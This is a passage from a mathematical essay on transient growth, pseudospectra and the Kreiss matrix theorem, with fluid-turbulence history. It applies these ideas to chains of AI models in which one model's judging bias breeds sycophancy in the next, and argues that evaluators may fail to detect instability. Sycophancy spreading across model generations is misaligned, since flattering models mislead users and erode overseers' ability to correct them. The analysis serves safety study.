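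Such a weak feedback is enough because each unit of sycophancy eventually produces exactly one new unit. The original unit fades by a tenth per generation, so it adds up to 10 units over all generations. At 0.02 per unit, these produce 0.2 units of new judging bias. Each generation keeps 0.8 of that bias, so it adds up to 1 unit over time, which produces 1 new unit of sycophancy.

With this feedback, a chain that starts with one unit of judging bias settles at 3.33 units of sycophancy and 0.33 units of judging bias. With a feedback of 0.03, the larger eigenvalue is 1.03, and the deviation eventually grows by 3% per generation without limit. For any two traits that retain fractions a and b of their deviations each generation, with a coupling c in one direction, a feedback of (1 − a)(1 − b)/c in the other direction produces an eigenvalue of 1, so a stronger coupling requires less feedback.

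Longer sequences of traits are more fragile. In the previous section's sequence of three traits, a feedback of only 0.008 from the first trait to the third gives the map an eigenvalue of 1. Without the couplings between traits, reaching an eigenvalue of 1 would take a change of 0.2.

These thresholds assume that the feedback persists. If it lasted only one generation, the chain would still be stable in the long run. But an evaluator who had estimated each entry of the worked example's matrix to within 0.05 could not tell whether the chain was stable, even though the estimated eigenvalues would be well below one.

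The condition number κ also guarantees that the smallest destabilising change is at least (1 − ρ)/κ. This follows because the resolvent equals V(zI − Λ)⁻¹V⁻¹, so its norm is at most κ divided by the distance from z to the nearest eigenvalue. In the worked example, the bound is 0.005. The true figure is about four times as large, but calculating the bound requires only ρ and κ.

### The Kreiss constant

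Pseudospectra can also prove that growth must happen. If a tiny change to a map can move an eigenvalue well outside the unit circle, then for some generations the unchanged map must behave much like an unstable one. The Kreiss constant measures this effect. Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives it in two equivalent forms:

K(A) = the supremum over |z| > 1 of (|z| − 1) ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖
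  = the supremum over ε > 0 of (ρ_ε(A) − 1)/ε.

A supremum is the smallest number that no value in a set exceeds, and ρ_ε(A) is the largest modulus of any point in the ε-pseudospectrum. The second form compares how far an eigenvalue can move beyond the unit circle with the size of the change that moves it. For a stable normal map, a change of size ε moves an eigenvalue by at most ε, and the eigenvalue must cover part of that distance just to reach the circle. K is then 1, its lowest possible value.

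In the worked example, a change of size ε ≈ 0.0898 can move an eigenvalue to about 1.1675. This exceeds 1 by 0.1675, and dividing that excess by ε gives 1.865. No other ε gives a higher ratio, so K = 1.865.

The Kreiss matrix theorem relates this constant to the largest amplification factor. For a map with n traits,

K(A) ≤ max over k of ‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ e n K(A),

where e is 2.718... and k can be any number of generations. For the worked example, it reads 1.87 ≤ 2.76 ≤ 10.1. The lower bound alone proves that some deviation grows by at least 87%. The upper bound is slightly better than the 10.7 that we obtained from κ and the largest singular value.

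The theorem also applies when the eigenvectors have merged and κ is infinite. For the map with three traits in sequence, K is 4.08 and the largest amplification factor is 7.85, in generation 9. The theorem's upper bound on this factor is 33.

The lower half has a short proof. For |z| > 1 we can expand the resolvent as

(zI − A)⁻¹ = I/z + A/z² + A²/z³ + ...

If no power of A has a norm above M, the norm of this sum is at most M(1/|z| + 1/|z|² + 1/|z|³ + ...), which equals M/(|z| − 1). Multiplying by |z| − 1 gives K ≤ M. So the resolvent can be large just outside the unit circle only if at least one power of A is large.

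This makes it possible to detect growth without following the chain. Trefethen (2005), a talk on the theory and uses of pseudospectra, includes the example of a stable 50 × 50 matrix. A change of size 0.01 can move one of its eigenvalues to 1.185, which proves that some deviation grows at least 18.5-fold. A change of 0.001 can produce an eigenvalue of 1.102, which raises this lower bound to 102-fold, and a change of 0.0001 raises it to 417-fold. For the 32-trait matrix above, Ransford reads from a plot that the resolvent norm at z = 1.01 exceeds ten million. Multiplying by 0.01 shows that deviations can grow more than 100,000-fold, a tenth of the true figure.

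The changes in these calculations can have complex entries, even though a model's judging bias can only change by a real amount. Trefethen stresses that we need complex changes even if we care only about real data, because the aim is to learn how the unchanged map behaves, and considering only real changes can hide growth. In the worked example, the restriction makes no difference because none of the entries are negative and the most effective changes are real.

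One weakness of this kind of lower bound is that it doesn't show when the growth happens. Trefethen makes the same complaint about the simple bounds and points to newer theorems that include time scales. The largest singular value gives a rough limit on how early the growth can happen. In the worked example, deviations can grow by at most a factor of 1.49 per generation, so they need at least two generations to reach a factor of 1.87. They reach 1.97 in generation 2, so the limit is exact here, but in other cases the growth could come much later.

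The other weakness is that K = 1 does not exclude growth. Suppose neither of two traits carries over to the next generation, but each unit of the second produces two units of the first, so that the rows of A are (0, 2) and (0, 0). A deviation of one unit in the second trait becomes two units in the first in generation 1 and disappears in generation 2. The deviation doubles even though K is exactly 1, so we still need the largest singular value of A to rule out growth altogether.

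K also gives poor warning of instability. As the feedback in the worked example rises from 0 to 0.02, K rises only to about 3.4. With any larger feedback, the spectral radius exceeds 1 and K is infinite. Mitchell proves that K varies continuously while the spectral radius is below 1, and gives a two-trait example in which K jumps from 1 to infinity at the boundary. The smallest destabilising change gives better warning because it falls steadily to zero as the spectral radius approaches 1.

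### Tightening and computing the bound

Heinz-Otto Kreiss published the theorem in 1962 as a test of whether approximate solutions of differential equations stay bounded when a computer advances them in small steps. His upper bound was too loose to be useful because it contained a number raised to the power nⁿ, where n is the number of traits. For ten traits, that exponent is ten billion.

*From the Buffon Needle Problem to the Kreiss Matrix Theorem* (Wegert and Trefethen, 1994) lists nine steps to the present bound. By the late 1970s the factor multiplying K had fallen to 32en²/π. Tadmor made it proportional to n in 1981, LeVeque and Trefethen reduced it to 2en in 1984, and Spijker reached en in 1991. For ten traits (n = 10), the four factors are about 2,770, 277, 54 and 27.

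The modern proof starts from Cauchy's integral formula, which recovers Aᵏ from the values of the resolvent on a circle around the eigenvalues. If the circle has radius r > 1, the formula gives

‖Aᵏ‖ ≤ rᵏ⁺¹ K / (r − 1).

Choosing r = 1 + 1/k makes the right-hand side less than e(k + 1)K. This bound depends on the number of generations but not on the number of traits. To get the other version, LeVeque and Trefethen integrated by parts, which turned the integral into the length of a curve traced by a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most n. They conjectured the maximum length of such a curve, and Spijker proved their conjecture.

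Wegert and Trefethen simplify Spijker's step with an idea from an 18th-century puzzle, in which the Comte de Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a ruled floor crosses a line. The answer extends to bent needles because the average number of crossings depends only on the needle's length. Wegert and Trefethen place the curve on a sphere and count its crossings with great circles. With one possible exception, every great circle meets the curve at most 2n times, so the curve's length is at most 2πn.

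For short chains with many traits, the bound with k + 1 is more useful than the bound with n. Spijker, Tracogna and Welfert (2003) state both. Suppose evaluators track 100 traits over five generations. The bound with n allows growth of up to 272K, whereas the proof by Cauchy's formula in Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices*, gives at most 14.9K in generation 5 and less in earlier generations.

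Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also show that some maps with many traits behave as if they had few. In the simplest case, the traits fall into two groups. Any two traits in the same group affect each other equally, while traits in different groups have effects on each other that are equal in size but opposite in sign. If the smaller group has q traits, 2q + 1 can replace n in the theorem. A map with 50 traits, two of them in the smaller group, would have a factor of 5e instead of 50e. Nobody has shown that inheritance between AI models follows this pattern, so the result would help only if measurements revealed it.

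K is hard to compute because the expression (|z| − 1)‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖ can have several peaks as z varies. A search that climbs to the nearest peak may miss the highest one, and a plot can miss a narrow peak between two grid points. People estimated K by these methods for decades, until Mitchell's 2019 paper gave the first algorithms guaranteed to find the highest peak to any desired accuracy. Their running time grows with the sixth power of the number of traits, or with the fourth power on average in a faster variant.

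The method in *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants* (Mitchell, 2019) reduces the work to n³ times the number of points at which the algorithm must evaluate certain functions. Both guarantees assume that rounding errors don't affect the result, and the second method also needs its interpolation to be accurate enough. The upper bound requires finding the highest peak, but an incomplete search can still give a lower bound. Every value of the expression is a lower bound on the largest amplification factor, so finding one value above 1 proves that some deviation grows.

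### What a small Kreiss constant allows

The theorem's upper bound has to loosen as we add traits, because LeVeque and Trefethen found matrices for which the ratio of the largest amplification factor to K approaches en as n increases. But K also increases without limit in their examples, so they left open whether a map with a moderate K could produce very large growth if it had enough traits.

Wegert and Trefethen point out that when K = 1, the growth factor is at most 2, however many traits there are. The earlier example with a coupling of 2 reaches this limit.

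Chalmoukis, Tsikalas and Yakubovich (2025), in *Operators with Small Kreiss Constants*, prove that for any K above 1, even within 1% of 1, there are maps whose growth increases faster than any fixed power of log n. The best previous result for K so close to 1 was growth proportional to the square root of log log n, which is barely any growth for a realistic n. For K above π + 1, about 4.14, Nikolski had already shown that the growth can reach one fifth of n^(1 − 2/K).

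These results concern very large n. With K = 10 and 100 traits, Nikolski's formula guarantees only that growth by a factor of 8 is possible, which adds nothing because 8 is less than K. With a million traits, the guaranteed factor is more than 12,000. The theorem of Chalmoukis and colleagues contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how much growth a 1% excess allows with ten or fifty traits. In practice, a K close to 1 is reassuring for a short list of traits, because the upper bound en is then modest, but it becomes less reassuring as the list gets longer.

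### What pseudospectra cannot determine

The eigenvalues of a map do not determine its transient growth. Its pseudospectra contain much more information, but they do not determine the growth completely either. Greenbaum and Trefethen showed this in 1993 by constructing two matrices with identical pseudospectra for every ε but different norms.

If two maps have identical pseudospectra, their largest singular values, which give the maximum amplification over one generation, differ by at most a factor of 2. Ransford (2007), in *On pseudospectra and power growth*, shows that the norms of the second and higher powers, which give the maximum amplification over two or more generations, can differ by any factor. Ostermann (2020), in *Pseudospectra and Simultaneous Power Control*, shows that for any two generations after the first, there are 10 × 10 matrices with identical pseudospectra whose amplification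 factors differ by as much as we like in both.

This can happen because the pseudospectra may not reflect every part of a map. Suppose the traits form two groups that don't affect each other. At each z, the norm of the resolvent is the larger of the two groups' resolvent norms. Changes to the second group therefore don't alter the pseudospectra as long as its resolvent norm stays below the first group's at every z. But the second group may still have the larger amplification factor in some generation.

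Two stable maps with identical pseudospectra have the same Kreiss constant K. The Kreiss theorem puts the peak growth of each between K and enK, so their peaks can differ by at most a factor of en, or about 27 for ten traits. The main things the pseudospectra do not determine are when the growth happens and how large it is in a given generation.

The pseudospectra use only the smallest singular value of zI − A. Using all the singular values removes much of the ambiguity. Ransford's survey shows that if two maps with n traits have the same singular values for every z, their amplification factors in any generation differ by at most a factor of √n. With three traits the amplification factors are equal, but with four they can differ.

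None of this affects the worked example. *Polynomially Isometric Matrices in Low Dimensions* (2020) proves that two 2 × 2 matrices with identical pseudospectra are the same map in rotated coordinates, so all their powers have equal norms. For a longer list of traits, a developer should compute ‖A⁷‖ directly to find the possible growth by the seventh generation, and use the pseudospectra to check how far an error in A could alter the long-run outcome.

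## What did fluid mechanics find, and can a temporary deviation become permanent?

Transient growth became famous through an old puzzle about how turbulence begins. A smooth, or laminar, flow can turn turbulent when its Reynolds number R is high enough. R rises with flow speed and channel width, and falls with viscosity. At high R, viscosity damps disturbances slowly. To predict the R at which turbulence begins, physicists traditionally linearised the equations of motion around the laminar flow and looked for an eigenvalue corresponding to an exponentially growing disturbance.

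In plane Poiseuille flow, where pressure drives fluid between two fixed plates, the first such eigenvalue appears at R = 5772, a figure that *Neutral curves and traveling waves in plane Poiseuille flow* (2026) traces to calculations by Orszag. In plane Couette flow, where the fluid lies between two plates that slide past each other, no such eigenvalue appears at any R. In the laboratory, however, plane Poiseuille flow becomes turbulent at R as low as about 1000 and plane Couette flow at about 350.

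The same method works well for a fluid heated from below and a fluid between a rotating inner cylinder and a stationary outer one. Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993) point out in *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* that the linear operators in those two problems are normal. The operators for flow between plates are very far from normal.

### Weak vortices and strong streaks

The 1993 paper measures a disturbance by its energy norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared velocity over the fluid. It gives formulas for the largest growth when every eigenvalue is stable and for the largest response to a steady push. The table lists the values these formulas give at the Reynolds numbers where experimenters first see turbulence.

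| | Fixed plates | Sliding plates |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues predict instability above | 5772 | never |
| Turbulence observed from about | 1000 | 350 |
| Largest transient growth | R/71.5 | R/29.1 |
| Its value at the observed onset | 14 | 12 |
| Largest response to steady forcing | (R/17.4)² | (R/8.12)² |
| Its value at the observed onset | 3,300 | 1,860 |

The response to forcing grows as R² because two effects multiply. A steady push keeps adding disturbances, which build up for a time of order R before viscosity removes them, and transient growth enlarges them by another factor of order R. Between fixed plates at R = 5000, still below the eigenvalue threshold, the response is about 83,000 times the input, which is the amplification "on the order of 10⁵" that the paper became known for.

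The physical mechanism is a one-way coupling. A weak vortex turning about an axis parallel to the flow lifts slow fluid away from a wall on one side and carries fast fluid towards the wall on the other. The displaced fluid keeps much of its forward speed for a while, so it forms a long streak that is slower or faster than the fluid around it. The vortex feeds the streak, but in the linear equations the streak does not sustain the vortex. In the earlier worked example, judging bias corresponds to the vortex and sycophancy to the streak.

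Physicists had known for about a century that such growth was possible, but not that it was so large. Trefethen and colleagues credit the discovery of its size to Gustavsson, to Henningson and coworkers, and to Butler and Farrell, who all published in the early 1990s. Baggett and Trefethen (1997) later acknowledged in *Low-dimensional models of subcritical transition to turbulence* that Boberg and Brosa had proposed many of the same ideas for pipes in 1988, in a paper the later groups had apparently not known about.

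Squire's theorem was one reason for the delay. He proved in 1933 that if a flow has an unstable three-dimensional eigenmode at some R, it has an unstable two-dimensional one at a lower R. Researchers who wanted the lowest unstable R therefore concentrated on two-dimensional disturbances. The theorem does not apply to temporary growth, however. Two-dimensional disturbances can grow temporarily, but much less than three-dimensional ones, which include the vortices and streaks.

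The pseudospectra show a similar sensitivity to the worked example, where a feedback of 0.02 was enough to give a stable map an eigenvalue of 1. For fixed plates at R = 5000, a change of size 0.000012 to the operator can destabilise the flow. The most effective change closes the loop by turning streaks back into vortices. That change is artificial, but in the 1993 calculations about 90% of random changes of size 0.001 also produced an unstable eigenvalue. Trefethen and colleagues suggest that imperfections in the walls might act as such changes in a laboratory.

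Pipe flow behaves similarly. In *Linear stability of pipe Poiseuille flow at high Reynolds number regime*, Chen, Wei and Zhang (2019) proved that its eigenvalues are stable when R is high, as numerical evidence had already suggested. In *Spectra and pseudospectra for pipe Poiseuille flow*, Trefethen, Trefethen and Schmid (1999) report that the largest transient growth at R = 10,000 is about 85-fold, and add that transient growth is not itself turbulence. In the linear equations, a disturbance that grows this much still dies out. It can persist only if some effect that the linear equations leave out acts while the disturbance is large.

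### Turning outputs back into inputs

Kelvin suggested in 1887 that laminar flow is stable at any viscosity, but that the limits of its stability become narrower as viscosity falls. In modern terms, the laminar state has a basin of attraction, the set of disturbances from which the flow returns to it, and this basin shrinks as R rises. Trefethen and colleagues illustrated how this might happen with a model of two variables, u for the streak and v for the vortex. Let ‖x‖ be the total size, √(u² + v²). The model is

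du/dt = −u/R + v − ‖x‖v
dv/dt = −2v/R + ‖x‖u.

Without the terms in ‖x‖, this is a continuous-time version of the coupled map in the worked example. Both variables decay, and v feeds u but not the reverse. At R = 10, the matrix that advances the linear part by one unit of time has rows (0.90, 0.86) and (0, 0.82), close to the rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8) used for sycophancy and judging bias. Starting from a pure vortex of size 1, the streak grows to R/4.

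The terms in ‖x‖ rotate the disturbance, turning some streak back into vortex. Their contributions to the rate of change of u² + v² cancel, so they add no energy, and the linear coupling supplies all of it.

Suppose that the vortex starts at a small size ε:

1. After a time of order R, linear growth has produced a streak of size about Rε.
2. The streak no longer excites growth, but the rotation converts it into new vortex at a rate of about (Rε)², since the term is quadratic.
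3. Over a time of order R, this adds up to a new vortex of size about R × (Rε)² = R³ε².
4. If R³ε² is smaller than ε, each round is weaker than the last and the disturbance dies. If it is larger, each round is stronger.

The two are equal when ε is of order 1/R³. Trefethen and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found the threshold directly:

| R | Largest linear growth | Threshold starting size | Threshold × R³ |
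|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 3.18 | 3.41 × 10⁻³ | 6.7 |
| 25 | 6.28 | 4.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 5.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 |

Each doubling of R doubles the linear growth and divides the threshold by eight. At R = 25, a disturbance that starts at 4 × 10⁻⁴ eventually decays, but one that starts at 5 × 10⁻⁴ grows to about 1 and stays there. This is growth by a factor of 2,000, while the linear part of the system alone can amplify a disturbance by a factor of at most 6.28.

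Setting both rates of change to zero gives the condition ‖x‖(1 − ‖x‖) = 2/R². At R = 25 it has two solutions, a steady state of size 0.997, where escaping disturbances settle, and an unstable steady state of size 0.0032, which lies on the basin boundary. A vortex at the threshold of 4.22 × 10⁻⁴ produces, by linear growth alone, a streak of about 0.0026, most of the way to 0.0032. Linear growth therefore brings the disturbance near the boundary, which exists because of the nonlinear terms.

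Reversing the direction of rotation leaves the linear part, and so the growth of 6.28, unchanged. But the condition for a steady state becomes −‖x‖(1 + ‖x‖) = 2/R², which has no solution, and every disturbance returns to zero. Baggett and Trefethen report that critics had raised this point, since a randomly chosen rotation has the wrong direction half the time.

Baggett, Driscoll and Trefethen (1995), in *A mostly linear model of transition to turbulence*, responded with a model of three variables, in which almost any energy-neutral mixing feeds part of the amplified disturbance back into the form that gets amplified. They examined four choices of mixing in detail at R = 100. Starting from a size of 10⁻⁵, the disturbance settled at a new steady state under one choice, entered a repeating cycle under another, became chaotic under a third and grew without limit under the fourth. Disturbances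 that started at 10⁻⁶ grew about a hundredfold and then decayed under all four choices. The threshold starting size for avoiding decay again fell as 1/R³, in these cases and for 50 random choices of mixing. So in this family of models, the linear part largely determines how small a disturbance can start and still avoid decay, and the nonlinear part determines what happens to it afterwards.

### Waleffe's objection

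Waleffe (1995), in *Transition in shear flows*, argued that these models omit the physics that determines whether turbulence appears. The disturbances with the largest transient growth are vortices and streaks that do not vary along the direction of flow. Under the full equations of motion, every such disturbance provably decays eventually, whatever its size. The vortices fade because they have no source of energy, and the streaks then fade because the vortices no longer sustain them. A search for the most amplified disturbance therefore finds one that cannot cause turbulence on its own.

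Waleffe also objected to the form of the nonlinearity. In a real flow, growing streaks mix fast and slow fluid, which reduces the difference in speed that produced them. This nonlinear effect tends to make the operator less non-normal and stop the growth. The Baggett, Driscoll and Trefethen model holds the background flow fixed, which gives it an unlimited supply of energy. When Waleffe replaced their mixing term with forms closer to the real equations, he obtained solutions that grew forever.

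In his view, the question is whether the flow has other states that can sustain themselves, and how large their basins are. He and his collaborators had followed simulated turbulence down to low Reynolds numbers to find the simplest process that keeps it going. Vortices create streaks, the streaks become unstable and start to waver along their length, and the wavering regenerates the vortices. He put this cycle into four equations:

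du/dt = −λu/R + mv − γw²
dv/dt = −μv/R + δw²
dw/dt = −νw/R + γuw − δvw
dm/dt = σ(1 − m)/R − uv.

The variables u, v and w are the sizes of the streaks, the vortices and the wavering, and m is the background difference in speed, which is 1 in laminar flow. The other Greek letters are positive constants. The term mv creates streaks, and −uv in the last equation reduces m as the streaks grow. Only w can renew the vortices. If w starts at zero, it stays at zero, so v decays exponentially and u eventually decays too.

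With Waleffe's constants and γ = 0.5, some disturbances can grow temporarily once R exceeds 20, but no steady state other than the laminar one exists until R reaches 98.6. Just below that value, a pure vortex produces a streak more than three times its own size. Above 98.6, the new states are stable only over a short range of R. Waleffe found that most disturbances return to laminar flow between about R = 101 and R = 356, although transient growth keeps increasing with R.

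In flow between sliding plates, some disturbances can grow once the Reynolds number R exceeds 20.7, but experimenters see turbulence only from about 350. Over most of the range between these values, disturbances can grow temporarily without leading to turbulence, which is a serious objection to treating growth as a sufficient cause.

Baggett and Trefethen used Waleffe's equations to test how small a disturbance can be and still escape when another state exists. With all the constants set to 1, the threshold falls as 1/R². When they removed the equation for m, so that growing streaks no longer weakened their own source, large disturbances behaved quite differently, but the threshold still fell as 1/R². This is consistent with Waleffe's estimate that the weakening is proportional to ε²R² for a vortex of size ε, which is only about 1/R² when ε is near 1/R². The loss of non-normality therefore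 matters for disturbances that are already large but has little effect on those near the threshold.

### Is non-normality necessary?

Before Waleffe's critique, Henningson and Reddy had argued in 1994 that turbulence below the eigenvalue threshold requires a linear mechanism for growth. Henningson, in *Transient growth and subcritical transition in shear flows*, later restated the argument. The nonlinear terms in the equations of motion conserve the energy of a disturbance, so they cancel when we compute how its size changes. If dx/dt = Ax plus such terms, then

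d‖x‖²/dt = xᵀ(A + Aᵀ)x,

and this holds for disturbances of any size. If A is normal and all its eigenvalues are stable, the right-hand side is negative for every x other than zero. Every disturbance then shrinks from the start, and no other state can exist. Some non-normality is therefore necessary.

Waleffe accepted the algebra but thought it proved very little. The energy equation shows only that some disturbance must be able to grow at first, which is true at some R for every laminar flow except one that rotates like a solid body. He wrote that showing transient growth matters substantially would require tracing its part in the nonlinear dynamics. He also drew the opposite practical lesson from non-normality, that it makes the nonlinear terms more important over a range of R. Linear theory predicts the onset of instability exactly when the operator is normal and the nonlinear terms conserve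 energy, but when the operator is non-normal, linear theory can't determine whether the flow is stable in that range.

The necessity argument does not carry over to chains of AI models, because nothing in training conserves the size of a deviation. In a chain with only one trait, the map is automatically normal. If a deviation of x in one model becomes 0.9x + 0.1x³ in the next, deviations smaller than 1 die out and larger ones grow without limit. The nonlinear term alone causes this growth. A chain can therefore have a boundary beyond which correction fails even if its map near the reference point is normal. Non-normality still matters because it lets smaller deviations reach such a boundary.

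### How small a disturbance is enough?

The thresholds in these models differ because the feedback works differently. In the two-variable model, the streak produces new vortex directly, which gave the 1/R³ rule. In a real flow, a streak that is uniform along its length can only enlarge other disturbances already present. Baggett and Trefethen describe this case with a streak of size Rε that lasts for a time of order R. Any small wavering grows exponentially at a rate of about Rε, so by the end it has grown by a factor of about exp(εR²). That factor is large only if ε exceeds roughly 1/R², which gives the threshold they measured in Waleffe's model. They guessed that real flows in pipes and channels have a threshold exponent between −2 and −1.

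The 1993 paper had conjectured an exponent below −1. An exponent of exactly −1 requires no transient growth, since it follows from balancing a quadratic term, ε², against viscous decay, ε/R. Waleffe's *On transition scenarios in channel flows* compares later estimates. Simulations by Reddy and colleagues suggested exponents as low as −5/4 for sliding plates and −7/4 for fixed plates, while Chapman's asymptotic analysis gave −1 and −3/2. Waleffe doubts that Chapman's figures are thresholds for turbulence, because they describe when streaks become unstable, and an unstable streak may break up and hasten the return to laminar flow.

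For pipes, published exponents ranged from about −1/4 to −3/2. In *Threshold amplitudes for transition to turbulence in a pipe*, Trefethen, Chapman and colleagues, including two of the experimenters, concluded that much of the disagreement came from different definitions of a disturbance's size. Converting the results to one definition gave an exponent of −3/2, give or take 0.3. At −3/2, doubling R reduces the smallest dangerous disturbance by a factor of about 2.8. The researchers call this exponent a rough working approximation, partly because nobody knew exactly what disturbance the water injected in the experiments had caused inside the pipe.

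Mathematicians have since proved that some flows stay close to laminar if the initial disturbance is small enough. According to *Transition threshold for the 3D Couette flow in a finite channel* (2020), this holds for the flow between sliding plates when the disturbance is smaller than a constant divided by R. The proof uses a stricter norm, which also counts how sharply the velocity varies from place to place, so it does not contradict a lower exponent in the energy norm. Two-dimensional flows tolerate larger disturbances. *Enhanced dissipation and stability threshold for the Navier–Stokes equations near Poiseuille flow* (2026) cites a guarantee by Ding and Lin for one such flow in which the safe size shrinks only as R^(−2/3).

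The critical value of 5772 comes from eigenvalue analysis, which describes the limit of infinitely small disturbances. *Stability analysis of transitional flows based on disturbance magnitude* (2025) calculates where flow between fixed plates loses stability for disturbances of different sizes. As the disturbances shrink, the calculated boundary approaches the one from eigenvalue analysis. In a pipe, turbulence usually appears at about R = 2000, but exceptionally careful experimenters have kept the flow laminar up to about 100,000, as Baggett and Trefethen note.

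Even when an unstable eigenvalue exists, non-normal effects may dominate at first. In *Unstable modes versus non-normal modes in supercritical channel flows*, Jovanović and Bamieh studied flow above the eigenvalue threshold, where exponential growth must eventually dominate. That growth is slow, and they found that non-normal effects were larger by orders of magnitude over long but finite times.

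By 2005 the two lines of work had moved closer together. Researchers had found pairs of self-sustaining wave patterns in channels and pipes. Waleffe describes the stronger pattern in each pair as an organising centre for turbulence, while the weaker one and the disturbances that lead to it lie on the boundary of the laminar basin. The unstable state of size 0.0032 in the two-variable model has the same role as the weaker pattern. Transient growth helps explain why the boundary lies so close to laminar flow in some directions, but the self-sustaining states are needed to explain why the boundary exists.

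Baggett and Trefethen mention arguments by Brosa and others that turbulence in such flows might be an extremely long transient rather than a permanent state. They set the possibility aside because it makes little difference to what anyone observes.

### Leaving the region where correction works

Suppose correction in a chain works as the linear map predicts while the total deviation is below 1, and may fail beyond that. If the map were normal, any start below 1 would be safe. In the worked example, the worst mixture of sycophancy and judging bias grows by a factor of 2.76, so a start in that direction is safe only up to 1/2.76, or about 0.36. A start of pure sycophancy never grows, so it is safe up to 1. The basin of safe starts is therefore narrower in the first direction than in the second, much as a flow can be stable under most disturbances but sensitive to weak vortices.

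Even a small initial error can therefore carry a chain out of Christiano's basin of attraction. Whether the chain stays out depends on how models behave outside the basin, which A does not describe.

Very sycophantic models might also become worse judges. Suppose that, in the worked example, each model adds 0.02 times the square of its sycophancy to the next model's judging bias. When sycophancy is small, this addition is negligible, so the map near the reference point is still A. When sycophancy reaches 1, the feedback per unit of sycophancy is 0.02, the level at which a constant feedback gave the map an eigenvalue of 1. With this addition, the chain has an unstable steady state at 1 unit of sycophancy and 0.1 units of judging bias.

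The table follows the sycophancy in two chains that start with slightly different amounts of judging bias and no sycophancy.

| Initial judging bias | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Linear prediction for generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86, falling | 0.33 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.18, rising | 0.39 |

The boundary lies at an initial judging bias of about 0.32, slightly below the estimate of 0.36. A chain that starts with sycophancy alone needs about 1.4 units to escape, more than four times as much. Slower decay makes the basin much narrower. If each model passed on 0.95 of its sycophancy and 0.90 of its judging bias, instead of 0.9 and 0.8, the rates of decay would halve and the threshold for judging bias would fall roughly eightfold, to about 0.04. Halving the rates of decay also lowers the threshold roughly eightfold in the two-variable model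 of turbulence.

The feedback could also have the opposite sign, for example if developers notice severe sycophancy and respond by training the next model to be a stricter judge. The map A near the reference point and its amplification factor of 2.76 stay the same. But a chain that starts with a full unit of judging bias, three times the previous threshold, reaches 2.4 units of sycophancy in generation 5 and then returns to the reference point after overshooting it slightly.

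So when two chains have identical linear maps, one can recover from a deviation while the other never does, and the difference may take a long time to show. In the table, the chain that recovers has a sycophancy score of 0.90 after ten generations, and the chain that doesn't has a score of 1.09. An evaluator with noisy measurements and only ten models to examine could easily fail to tell them apart.

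## Does the growth depend on how deviations are measured?

In the worked example, the growth factor of 2.76 depends on treating one unit of judging bias as equal in size to one unit of sycophancy. Evaluators could choose other units. For every stable map, some way of measuring deviations makes them all shrink in every generation. A sceptic could therefore dismiss transient growth as an artefact of badly chosen units.

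### A measure that always shrinks

Suppose that the spectral radius of A is below one, and let

P = I + AᵀA + (A²)ᵀA² + (A³)ᵀA³ + ...

The sum converges because the powers of A eventually shrink geometrically. Multiplying it by Aᵀ on the left and A on the right turns each term into the next one, so AᵀPA is the same sum without its first term. Therefore

P − AᵀPA = I,

which is called the discrete Lyapunov equation. Now define the P-size of a deviation x as √(xᵀPx). Multiplying the equation by xᵀ on the left and x on the right gives

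(P-size of Ax)² = (P-size of x)² − ‖x‖².

So the P-size of every nonzero deviation falls in every generation. *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) uses this argument to show that each generation multiplies the P-size by at most √(1 − 1/λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. In the worked example, the rows of P are (5.26, 16.9) and (16.9, 92.6), and λ is 95.7, so the P-size falls by at least 0.5% per generation.

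The definition of P explains why this works. The squared P-size is

‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖² + ‖A²x‖² + ...,

the sum of the squared lengths that the deviation will have in this generation and all later ones. A generation later, the first term has dropped out, so the sum must be smaller. One unit of judging bias has a P-size of 9.6 because the sum already includes the sycophancy that it will cause. Over six generations the P-size falls to 8.3, while the ordinary length rises from 1 to 2.71.

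### How much the units must be distorted

The P-size also limits growth in ordinary length. Let λmax and λmin be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. Since the P-size never rises,

λmin ‖x(k)‖² ≤ x(k)ᵀPx(k) ≤ x(0)ᵀPx(0) ≤ λmax ‖x(0)‖².

So no deviation can grow by more than √(λmax/λmin), the square root of P's condition number. In the worked example this is √(95.7/2.10) = 6.75, a tighter limit than the 10.1 from the Kreiss matrix theorem. The proof only requires that the P-size never rises, so other choices of P can give tighter limits, and the best choice gives 3.70. *On the Maximization of Real Sequences* (2025) describes earlier work that computes bounds of this kind by numerical optimisation.

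The same inequality is a partial answer to the sceptic. If a map can enlarge some deviation by a factor of M, then any P that removes the growth must distort the units so much that it counts some deviations at least M times as heavily as others of the same length. For Ransford's 32-trait matrix, M is just over a million. Jin and Li (2023), in *Lax Equivalence for Hyperbolic Relaxation Approximations*, give a continuous-time version of the Kreiss theorem that includes a converse. If a single bound limits the growth in a whole family of systems, then each system has a measure that removes its growth, and a single bound limits the distortion in all of these measures.

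In the worked example, a simple reweighting removes the growth. If we count one unit of judging bias as w units, the coupling of 1 becomes 1/w and the diagonal entries stay the same. Growth requires a coupling above 0.26, so it disappears once w is at least 3.8. At that weight, if a chain starts with one unit of judging bias, the size of its deviation is 3.8 at first, 3.2 in generation 1 and 2.9 in generation 6. Sycophancy still rises to 2.69, as before, but the sceptic concludes that the deviation was already that bad at the start.

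The required weight also depends on how we combine the two traits into one number:

| Size of a deviation | Weight on judging bias at which no deviation grows |
|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3.8 |
| Sum of the two | 5 |
| Larger of the two | 10 |

A weight of 0.1 instead raises the largest growth factor from 2.76 to about 27. A growth factor therefore depends on both the map and the measure, and it means little until someone has justified the measure.

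### Where the weights should come from

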